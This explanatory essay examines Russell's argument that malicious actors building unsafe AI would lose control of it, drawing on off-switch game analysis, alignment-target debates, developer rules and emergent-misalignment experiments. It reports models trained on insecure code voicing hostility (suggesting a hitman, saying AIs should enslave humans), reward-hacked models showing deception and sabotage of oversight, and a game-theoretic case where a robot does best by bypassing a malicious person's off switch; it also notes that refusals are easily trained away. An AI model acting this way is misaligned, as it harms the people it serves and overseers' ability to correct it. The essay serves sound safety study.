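# Malicious actors who build unsafe AI, and whether they could control it

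## What is the problem?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends to use AI to harm others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries less that such actors will achieve their aims than that they will fail. He explains why in two pages of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

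Russell's two pages under the heading "Misuse" follow a discussion of regulation, in which he supposes that engineers have learned to build "provably beneficial" AI. Such AI aims only at what people prefer, starts out uncertain what that is, and therefore asks permission and lets people switch it off. Governments could then require software to follow approved design templates before anyone sells it or connects it to the internet, much as Apple tests applications before admitting them to its App Store. The software industry would find such rules painful, and they would be "intolerable for Dr. Evil", Russell's name for a villain who plots world domination from a bunker. Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would have an incentive to get round any limit on design, because they want machines that will control weapons or plan and commit crimes. Russell writes that the main danger is that their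 schemes "would fail by losing control over poorly designed intelligent systems", particularly systems with evil objectives and access to weapons.

In July 2019, before the book came out, the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* included a question about what he had called the "Dr. Evil" problem. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the next Dr. Evil might "remove the safety catch" and deploy a system that ends up destroying the world he meant to take over. The book's sentence about such schemes failing does not describe the outcome, but on the next page Russell compares creating uncontrolled AI programs to creating pandemic organisms.

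The argument breaks down into four claims.

1. **A safe design will not serve harmful ends.** A machine that aims at what people prefer has to count the victims among them. Whether that makes it useless to a malicious actor depends on how the design weighs his wishes against theirs, and so on why he would avoid a safe design at all.
2. **Malicious actors will therefore use unsafe designs.** This needs people with the motive and the means. The question to ask is who would release such a system, and whether they could get one.
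3. **Unsafe systems may escape the people who use them.** Here there are three things to find out: whether an AI trained to do harm still obeys its trainer, how people lose control of what they release, and what experiments and incidents have shown so far.
4. **The result may be worse than what they planned.** This is the least obvious of the four, since many failed crimes do less damage than successful ones. It calls for a comparison between the scheme that fails and the scheme that works.

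Russell asserts most of this in a few sentences and gives no probabilities. If the claims hold, the remaining questions are whether the risk would deter malicious actors and what everyone else could do before and after a release.

### Agents, objectives and weights

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. By Russell's definition, even a thermostat is an agent, since it reads the temperature and switches the heating. The agents at issue here can do much more, as when an assistant program reads someone's email, books a flight and pays for it. An estate agent acts for a client, but Russell notes in a 2021 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that "agent" in AI does not imply acting on anyone's behalf. Calling a system an agent therefore doesn't imply that it will obey the person who switched it on.

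An agent's objective is the result that its actions aim at. If a navigation app's objective is the shortest driving time, it will send a driver who hates toll roads down one whenever that is fastest, unless she has entered that preference too. In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, people build a machine around a fixed objective that they supply. He thinks people can almost never state their wishes completely enough for this to be safe in a very capable machine. He likes to cite King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and starved. In the 2021 essay, he expects such a machine to secure its objective in advance by acquiring resources and defending itself against anyone who might interfere. That would include its owner, if he changed his mind about the objective.

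A system can be "poorly designed" in this sense even if it is carefully built. In an interview with Alex Woodson (2020) of the Carnegie Council, a research institute on ethics in international affairs, Russell said that the more engineers succeed at the standard model, the worse it gets. A malicious actor who hires excellent engineers and has them follow the standard model could still end up with a poorly designed system.

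The argument still has a gap. Dr. Evil's wish to do harm implies that he would build an AI that is unsafe for other people, but not one that is unsafe for him. He would like a loyal AI that serves his wishes and gives nobody else's interests any weight of their own. Russell partly concedes this to Woodson. He says that people generally want weapons "to do what they're told and nothing more", and he thinks it unlikely that anyone would give an autonomous weapon the mental capability to take over the world. The best reply on Russell's behalf is probably that loyalty is hard to build. A machine has to learn what its owner wants from the same kind of incomplete instructions that ruined Midas, and an owner with monstrous wishes is no better at spelling them out than anyone else. How much of the four-claim argument survives seems to depend largely on how good that reply is.

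A malicious actor also has to get hold of a system. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how an AI model responds to input. They fit in a computer file. A developer that keeps the file and sells access to the model can refuse requests or ban users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain, and its developer cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

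*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors and Russell on its steering committee, estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. It says that their spread after release is irreversible and that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Misuse of such models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

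The case has changed since 2019. Russell imagined someone evading a rule to avoid using a required design, but the rule did not exist and nobody had finished the design. He acknowledged that a regulation requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would carry no weight, because the terms had no precise meaning yet. Today's malicious actor has an easier job, because he can download a model and train away its refusals. Those refusals protect other people, so removing them does not necessarily make the model harder for him to direct, and only experiments can show whether it does.

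### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a scammer might have a chatbot write letters to cheat pensioners out of their savings, and the chatbot would do just what he wants. Loss of control happens when the people who released a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it, much as a gardener loses control of a bonfire when the wind carries it over the fence.

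Official definitions of loss of control disagree about whose control counts, which matters a good deal for Russell's argument. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's stricter definition, under which the system operates outside *anyone's* control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Suppose a gang releases an agent that stops responding to its commands, and a cloud company shuts the agent down the next morning. The gang's loss of control is enough to make its scheme fail, even though humanity has not lost control of the agent. For the world-destroying outcome in Russell's 2022 essay, the agent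 must also get past the cloud company and everyone else who might stop it.

The example also suggests that control can be lost by degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, attributes to Russell's book the older view that a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. The paper itself treats loss of control as varying in severity and over time, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that both the European definition and an earlier version of the Safety Report's allow for such a spectrum. The graded view looks more useful for analyzing malicious actors, because it lets one ask how much control a criminal has lost and whether anyone else still has some.

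Writers on AI risk usually discuss misuse and loss of control separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers malicious use in its own group of chapters and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. The *Singapore Consensus* also has separate headings for them. The European code lists possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Nearly everything on the list is a trait or behaviour of AI systems, and the list does not mention a person who deliberately lets one run uncontrolled.

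There is a sensible reason for the separation, which is that the remedies differ. Against misuse, one tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. Against loss of control, one tests the system, watches it and keeps a way to switch it off, and all of that presupposes a developer who wants to. Dr. Evil fits neither plan well. He resembles an arsonist who sets fire to a neighbour's shed and burns down the street, his own house included. Tests and off-switches are little help if the developer leaves them out. And a police force that estimates the damage from what the arsonist wants will prepare for a burnt shed. (Fire is the milder case in one way, since it has no objective to defend when the fire engine arrives.)

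Russell later helped build a scheme that can at least describe the mixture. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. It notes that most research on risks at this scale had focused on a single advanced system whose aims diverge from human ones. Dr. Evil's case is only partly deliberate, because he means to release the system and do harm with it but does not intend what it does after he loses control of it.

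### Russell's conclusions

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that rules on AI design are worth having even though some people will get round them, just as laws against murder are worth having even though people break them. But he says this evasion creates "a very serious policing problem". He thinks the world is already losing to malware (hostile software such as computer viruses) and to cybercrime generally, for which he cites an estimate of over two billion victims and a cost of around $600 billion a year. Highly intelligent malware would be much harder to defeat. As a start, he proposes international action on cybercrime, along with a shared understanding that creating uncontrolled AI is suicidal. He takes little comfort from the idea of using protective AI systems to fight malicious ones.

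He sounded no more hopeful later. On the summary slide of a September 2020 lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he called provably beneficial AI possible and desirable, but described the problems of misuse and overuse (people's growing dependence on machines) as "completely unsolved". In the 2021 essay he expected economic incentives to favour strict design standards early on, but called enforcement "more problematic, given our lack of success in containing malware".

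Malware is good evidence that people will evade rules about software when they benefit, but it is weaker evidence that they will lose control of what they make, because much of that $600 billion presumably comes from crimes that went as the criminals intended.

Laws against murder work partly by deterrence, which can take two forms. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, as when a shop prosecutes shoplifters. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to work, as when the shop keeps its razors in a locked cabinet. Design rules with penalties attached would deter by punishment, while measures that keep capable models or computing power from criminals would deter by denial. If Russell is right about the danger, malicious actors also have a reason to hold back called self-deterrence, the fear of what their own weapon would do to them.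 But that restrains only people who believe the danger is real and don't want to be among the victims.

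## Why would a malicious actor avoid a safe design?

Russell derives the design that Dr. Evil would find intolerable from three principles listed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Under the last principle, a machine would learn from criminals' behaviour too, but it can learn what someone wants without adopting the wish. If it watches a burglar, it learns that he wants the jewellery, and it can infer from the lock on the door that the owner wants to keep it. Russell addressed this in his 2016 *Scientific American* article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, writing that some people are "just plain evil and should be neither helped nor emulated".

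The principles refer to human preferences and do not mention an owner. The design's usefulness to Dr. Evil therefore depends on how engineers program it to treat its owner's preferences.

### The assistance game

The mathematical model behind the design is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on how well the outcome satisfies the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences.

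Russell gives an example in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides. A woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and it treats every split as equally likely. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

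Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would then infer that she cares mostly about staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. To teach the robot what she wants, she can give up two cents and make one of each instead, worth $1.00. The robot then infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

The robot acts the same way in larger games. It starts with a range of possible preferences, observes what the person does, shifts its belief towards the preferences that would explain it, and picks the action with the best expected payoff. Where it has learned nothing, it mostly leaves things alone. Russell reasons that the world is roughly as it is because people have arranged it to suit their preferences, so a change made in ignorance will usually make something worse. For example, the robot would not need to ask a town's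 residents about electricity to decide against cutting off their power.

All this is still closer to theory than to a product, so there is no finished safe design yet for a malicious actor to reject. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that computing the best strategies during play is intractable in general. They identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly, because one well-chosen human move reveals the goal, and they tested their method on a simple block-building task.

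A more awkward problem for Russell's argument is that the basic game has only one human in it. If that human is Dr. Evil, the robot learns what he wants, asks him when it is unsure, and tries to get it for him. The game treats his victims as part of the environment, like the paperclips, so they matter only as far as he cares about them. He would probably pay a good deal for this design rather than avoid it.

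### Whose preferences count?

An AI is useless to a malicious actor only if it gives weight to other people's interests. Suppose a fraud is worth +10 to the AI's operator and −100 to its victims in total. An AI that weighs everyone equally scores the fraud at 10 − 100 = −90 and doing nothing at 0, so it does not commit the fraud. A loyal AI, which gives weight only to its operator, scores the same fraud at +10 and commits it.

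These two machines are the ends of a scale. Russell's slides cite a result by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose people share the same beliefs about the future, and a policy can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. Harsanyi showed that such a policy maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, but his result doesn't specify the weights. In the fraud example, the machine goes ahead whenever it gives a victim's loss less than a tenth of the weight it gives the operator's gain. So for many crimes, a malicious actor could use a machine that gives some weight to other people's interests, rather than one that is wholly indifferent to them.

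In the ninth chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a loyal robot, Robbie, whose owner Harriet has promised to attend both her anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general on the same evening. Robbie solves the problem by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. A loyal Robbie would never do this if Harriet were considerate, because she would not want it, but if she were indifferent to others, he might also empty strangers' bank accounts for her. Russell considers making owners strictly liable for what their robots do, but rejects this remedy because Robbie would take care not to be caught.

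A machine that counts everyone's utility could still help a sadist. Suppose the operator is cruel rather than greedy, and his pleasure in his victims' loss of 100 is worth 150 to him. A machine that only adds up utilities would score the attack at +50 and help him. Russell therefore separates the utility a person gets from his own well-being from the utility he gets from other people's, which is positive for a kind person and negative for a sadist. He proposes to set the negative terms to zero, following Harsanyi, who held that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another. This removes the cruel operator's 150, and the attack scores −100.

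This correction does nothing about greed. The fraudster wants the money and may bear his victims no ill will, so his +10 still counts, and the machine refuses to help him only because their losses are larger. If he enjoyed the money at +120, the machine would help him steal it. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a person whose gains far outweigh everyone else's a "utility monster", and Russell's slides list the problem without solving it. Envy and pride are harder to handle than sadism. They also involve satisfaction in being better off than others, and the slides propose the same treatment for them, but many ordinary ambitions contain some of both. In the 2021 essay, Russell still counted the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems.

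A malicious actor might also try to fool a machine that takes everyone's preferences into account. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people and notes that Allan Gibbard's impossibility theorem from social choice theory applies to the general case. The theorem implies roughly that unless one person dictates the outcome, someone will sometimes gain by acting strategically instead of showing what he really wants. Dr. Evil could behave as if he cared deeply about vaccine research. Russell's two pages on misuse leave out this option of using the safe design and deceiving it.

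### Who holds the off switch?

Russell also calls the design safe because a machine built this way lets people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with his three co-authors on the original assistance game, models this as a game in which the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it would like to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

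Suppose the robot is considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to people in general. Acting at once has an expected value of half of 40 minus half of 60, or −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-meaning human who knows the action's real value will permit it if it is worth +40 and stop it if it is worth −60. Waiting is therefore worth half of 40 plus half of 0, or +20, so the robot does best to wait.

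Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. Write *U* for the value of the action and Δ for what the robot gains by waiting, compared with the better of its other two options. If the human always permits the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, then

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value. Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that *U* could go either way. In the example it is 20 − 0 = 20. If the robot is certain about *U*, it has nothing to learn from the human and Δ falls to zero.

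The proof assumes that the human chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also model people who make mistakes, from those who are nearly always right to those who press the switch at random. If the person presses at random, waiting is worth −5 in the earlier numerical example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot belief and human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

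Dr. Evil is worse than a switch-holder who chooses at random, because he knows which case is real and permits only the harmful one. Waiting for him is worth half of −60 plus half of 0, or −30, compared with −10 for acting at once and 0 for switching off. The 2016 paper has no such villain because *U* there is the switch-holder's own utility, but the same arithmetic applies if *U* stands for what happens to everyone. If the robot doesn't know who holds the switch and assigns a probability *q* to that person being malicious, waiting is worth 20 − 50*q*, so it should defer only while *q* is below 40%.

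Above that figure, the robot's best choice depends on the payoffs of the action. In this example it switches itself off, which makes it useless to a malicious human. But if the payoffs were +60 and −40, acting at once would be worth +10 on average and deferring to a malicious human would be worth −20, so the robot would do best to act without asking him. A machine that serves everyone may therefore have a reason to get around a malicious person's off switch. For Dr. Evil, the possibility that a beneficial machine could work against him is a stronger reason to avoid it than the possibility that it would be useless.

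If a malicious actor can build an AI that serves only him, the same theorem gives it a reason to defer to him, provided he is good at judging his own interests. When *U* measures his wishes instead of everyone's, he takes the role of the well-meaning human in the original game, who permits what he likes and stops what he doesn't. An AI that is unsure what he wants then gains by leaving him the off switch.

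### Obedience without restraint

The word "safe" therefore covers both obeying the operator and not harming anyone else. A getaway driver wants excellent brakes and steering but will disconnect a speed limiter. Similarly, a malicious actor wants a system that obeys him, but he avoids a safe design because it is also built not to harm others.

Research on making AI obedient could therefore help a malicious actor. Seth Herd raised this worry in the title of an essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* "Alignment" usually means making an AI's goals match human ones, but it can be defined so narrowly that an aligned AI is still dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI aligned in the narrow technical sense if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They then ask who belongs to the "alignment target", the group whose goals the AI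 serves. The AI gives no weight to people outside that group, so there is no limit to how badly it may treat them. If the group has only one member, alignment in this sense is the same as loyalty to that person.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the point to future systems that surpass people at nearly every mental task. Such a system may take power for itself if it is misaligned, and the people who control it may take power if it is aligned. They add that someone with a badly misaligned system could not use it to carry out a deliberate plan, because it would not reliably do what that person wanted. This supports Russell's expectation that malicious actors' schemes would fail, but it also implies that more of those schemes would succeed as AI systems became more obedient.

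One reply is to define alignment more broadly, so that an aligned AI serves everyone with a moral claim and better alignment means better protection. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this works by definition but doubt that it helps much in practice, because alignment techniques don't determine whose interests the AI serves. They note that the researchers who developed constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on another model's feedback, guided by written principles, acknowledged that it makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Companies do reduce this risk by training their models to be harmless as well as helpful, but a tiny amount of further training can undo the effect.

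A more promising reply is that alignment comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system whose goals match its operator's today from one whose goals also change when the operator's do. A blackmailer might threaten to shut down a hospital's computers, intending to call off the attack once the hospital pays. If his system has adopted the goal of shutting the hospital down and cannot update it, he loses the ransom and perhaps control of the system. Long schemes need a system that keeps obeying as the operator's plans change, which is presumably harder to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it may even be possible to align a system well enough to prevent a takeover without making it very useful for catastrophic crimes. But they warn that the opposite could also happen, since a very powerful system might need to obey only once to do catastrophic damage.

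West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, take the objection further and argue that the better a model is aligned, the easier it may be for a malicious actor to misalign. To teach a model to be good, developers have to teach it to distinguish clearly between good and bad. Once the model represents that difference cleanly, an adversary may find it easier to switch its behaviour from good to bad while leaving its other abilities intact.

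The word "may" matters because West and Aydin's article is an opinion piece that asks other researchers to formalize the paradox and study it systematically. Their argument is also about making a virtuous model vicious, whereas Dr. Evil needs a model that is both vicious and obedient. If developers have taught a model that heeding its overseers is part of being good, cleanly reversing its values could also leave it inclined to disobey him. Whether harmful training does this is an experimental question, but if it does, the model would be more dangerous without being more useful to him.

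The objection seems sound, but it limits Russell's argument more than it refutes it. Malicious actors are likely to lose control of their systems if capable AI spreads before anyone has learned to make it reliably loyal. If someone learns this first, or if malicious actors can download a model that is already loyal, the main worry becomes that their schemes will succeed.

### The developers' published rules

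Companies that sell AI have to decide how much of each property they want, and two of the largest publish their decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does so in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the edition of 29 October 2026, which is organized around five values. Four are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and taking care over the work. The fifth, and the foundation, is faithfulness to what people intend. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this means understanding what OpenAI, developers and users want, and using judgment where that understanding isn't enough, rather than obeying to the letter.

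OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the people whom the model should obey. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's boundaries include red lines, which in the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* forbid any use of the models to facilitate grave harms such as terrorism, mass surveillance, or the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that these lines have not changed. He also finds that the list of risks still includes harmful instructions from users and developers, so OpenAI recognizes that a model can do damage by being obedient.

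Under the new edition, the model should be more obedient in some ways. A new section, which Mowshowitz welcomes, says the model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag evidence that someone has compromised its oversight. Other additions apply to tricks that a malicious user might try. The model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden part. Unless explicitly told otherwise, it should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when someone describes the task as a simulation.

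A model that followed these rules would refuse to help with the fraud, as Russell's machine would, but for a different reason. It would refuse because a rule above the user's authority forbids the crime, not because it had added up the victims' losses and arrived at −90. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and not one that its models should pursue by themselves. This departs from Russell's first principle. It gives the model less reason to overrule people for their own good, but it makes the model's restraint depend on whoever writes the top layer of rules.

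Dr. Evil is at the bottom of that ranking if he is a paying customer. If he has a model's weights and can retrain it, he can write his own Spec and put himself at the top. Even models that nobody has tampered with cannot be counted on for perfect restraint, since OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Still, the January 2026 edition combines the same two properties. Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, but it may refuse an order it judges wrong, as a conscientious objector would. The constitution also lists a few things Claude should never do for anyone, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

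The constitution also covers theft of Claude's weights. Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, without deceiving or sabotaging the thief or resisting shutdown or retraining. In the off-switch game, this is close to the move worth 0, which in the original example beats both deferring to a malicious human and acting on one's own. It gives up the possible gain in the other example, where the robot did best by bypassing the human, but it also means the machine never learns to bypass anyone. A thief who only switches the model on should therefore get very little out of it. But because Claude should not resist retraining, a thief with some skill and computing power can try to train this passivity away.

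## Does an AI trained to do harm still obey the person who trained it?

A criminal who retrains a model to do harm may change more than he meant to. Since early 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that narrow training on harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. If that bad behaviour includes disobeying the trainer, then training a model to do harm also makes it harder to control, which would support Russell's 2019 claim that Dr. Evil would lose control of his AI.

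### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known experiment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of new examples, 6,000 in this case. Each example paired an ordinary request for programming help with code that contained a security flaw. Neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw. Afterwards, as one would expect, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

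Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had an unmodified GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later model.

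Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests (jailbreak fine-tuning). The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples openly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. None of the three became misaligned in the way that models trained on unrequested insecure code did. Because the third kind learned from identical code, the researchers suspect that the difference comes from the intent the examples imply, which is malicious when the assistant secretly sabotages a trusting user but helpful when the user asked for the code.

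This is rather good news for Dr. Evil. He wants a model that says yes to harmful requests, so his training would probably resemble the comparisons more than the main experiment. The jailbreak-tuned models complied with such requests without turning broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically went on refusing them, so the more hostile model was also the less useful accomplice. (Teaching is a harmless reason to ask for bad code, and an openly cruel request might have a different effect, but the jailbreak comparison at least suggests that compliance with harmful requests does not by itself spread into general hostility.)

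### Which data and which models

The effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and found broad misalignment in every case. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by proposing a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than blatantly wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

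Some models seem to resist the effect. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models, and other work they review found that it usually grows with model size. But part of this resistance comes from the test. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, like the training examples, every model they had trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including some that had seemed unaffected. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, reached a misalignment rate of 40%. So a malicious actor can't count on avoiding the problem by choosing a small model, and the problem would probably be worse in the most capable model he could get.

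### Why harmful training spreads

The leading explanation is that the training strengthens a villainous character. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write such code, and an easy way for training to do this is to strengthen the whole pattern behind a villain's speech. The model then also becomes more likely to say other things a villain would say.

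Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate patterns called features, and searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the harmful training. The most influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Wang and colleagues also rewarded some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, for giving wrong answers. Afterward, the models' written thinking sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

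The same explanation seems to hold for open-weight models, which a malicious actor is more likely to retrain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them almost to their starting point. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the villain persona exists before harmful training, since its method extracts the persona from models that have not had any.

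It is less clear whether this villain would obey its trainer. Vetter and colleagues report that harmful training also weakens features connected with the model's identity as an assistant. Obedience is part of an assistant's role, so this is weak evidence that harmful training could make the model less obedient to its trainer. But stories on the web also include many henchmen and contract killers, who are dangerous to nearly everyone except their employer. The persona experiments measure only how villainous a model has become, so an obedient villain could score as high as a rebellious one.

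*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the further possibility that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether a model can shift towards a harmful character without this damage. The result would matter to an operator because a model that mixes up its characters might follow orders in one conversation and ignore them in the next, while a model with a stable harmful character would at least be consistent.

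A malicious actor who trains a model to do one narrow harm may be unable to leave the rest of its behavior unchanged. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task. They found no strong run in which the model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Betley and colleagues likewise concluded that stopping the training early would not be a simple fix.

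Reversing the damage afterwards is much easier. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, retraining on about 120 examples of secure code removed practically all of the misalignment that 6,000 insecure examples had caused. Retraining on a similar amount of good health advice left a misalignment rate of 0.5%. That model still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code, which suggests that general misalignment can disappear while some of the narrow habit remains. This is reassuring for an honest developer, but it also means that a malicious actor might keep the harm he wanted and remove the rest with little extra training.

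The person who trained the model would first have to notice the problem. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. Someone who tested a new model with a few questions could easily miss either fault.

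### Models trained only to be helpful

OpenAI has some internal models that it trained to answer every query and never trained to refuse harmful ones. These "helpful-only" models are probably the closest published example of what a malicious actor would want. Wang and colleagues found that the helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7% on the same misalignment test. Its faults were confined to a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general misalignment. This result agrees with the jailbreak comparison, and together they are the strongest evidence that a model can lose its refusals without becoming hostile to everyone.

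Harmful training can still misalign a helpful-only model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the trainer scores a model's own answers instead of supplying answers to copy. With this method, the helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. A malicious actor who removes a model's refusals and then rewards it for doing harm might therefore end up with a more misaligned model than if he had left the refusals in.

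But the graders in that experiment rewarded wrong answers to people who wanted right ones. Dr. Evil would reward a model for following his orders to harm other people. Harming the user and harming others at the user's request have very different effects in the insecure-code experiment, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

### Hostility, disobedience and unreliability

Research on emergent misalignment often uses a single score to cover kinds of behaviour that a malicious actor would rate very differently. He may not mind a system that is hostile to people in general, but he would mind one that disobeys him. He also has to worry about an unreliable system, which more or less follows his instructions but does the work badly or misreports the results.

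Most of the experiments measure whether a model is hostile, not whether it obeys the person who trained it. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows "malicious intent to harm or control humans" or promotes illegal or unethical acts. By that standard the advice to rob a bank is misaligned, even if the user wants to rob one. A swindler who sets a chatbot on his victims might welcome a model that gives its users bad advice, but it might also give him bad advice when he asks it a question. In the insecure-code examples the user was the victim, and nothing in them would teach a model to distinguish its owner from his targets.

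There is less evidence about disobedience. A model that says AIs should enslave humans is presumably including its operator, but saying so in answer to a question is not the same as trying to do it. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they warn that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. Scattered malice is a nuisance to an operator, but a system would have to pursue a goal steadily to escape the operator's control, and these models showed no sign of that.

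The most relevant result comes from training that had no harmful content. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems by reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. One model trained this way scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so it was not hostile in general, but such models showed more deception, hallucination and sabotage of oversight. Wang and colleagues call these studies preliminary.

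Still, this looks like the kind of disobedience that should worry Dr. Evil, and a badly chosen reward caused it. That is King Midas's mistake, which is Russell's own reason for expecting such schemes to fail, so this result supports his argument better than emergent misalignment does. A malicious actor who rewards results without checking how his system got them would have this problem whether or not the task was harmful.

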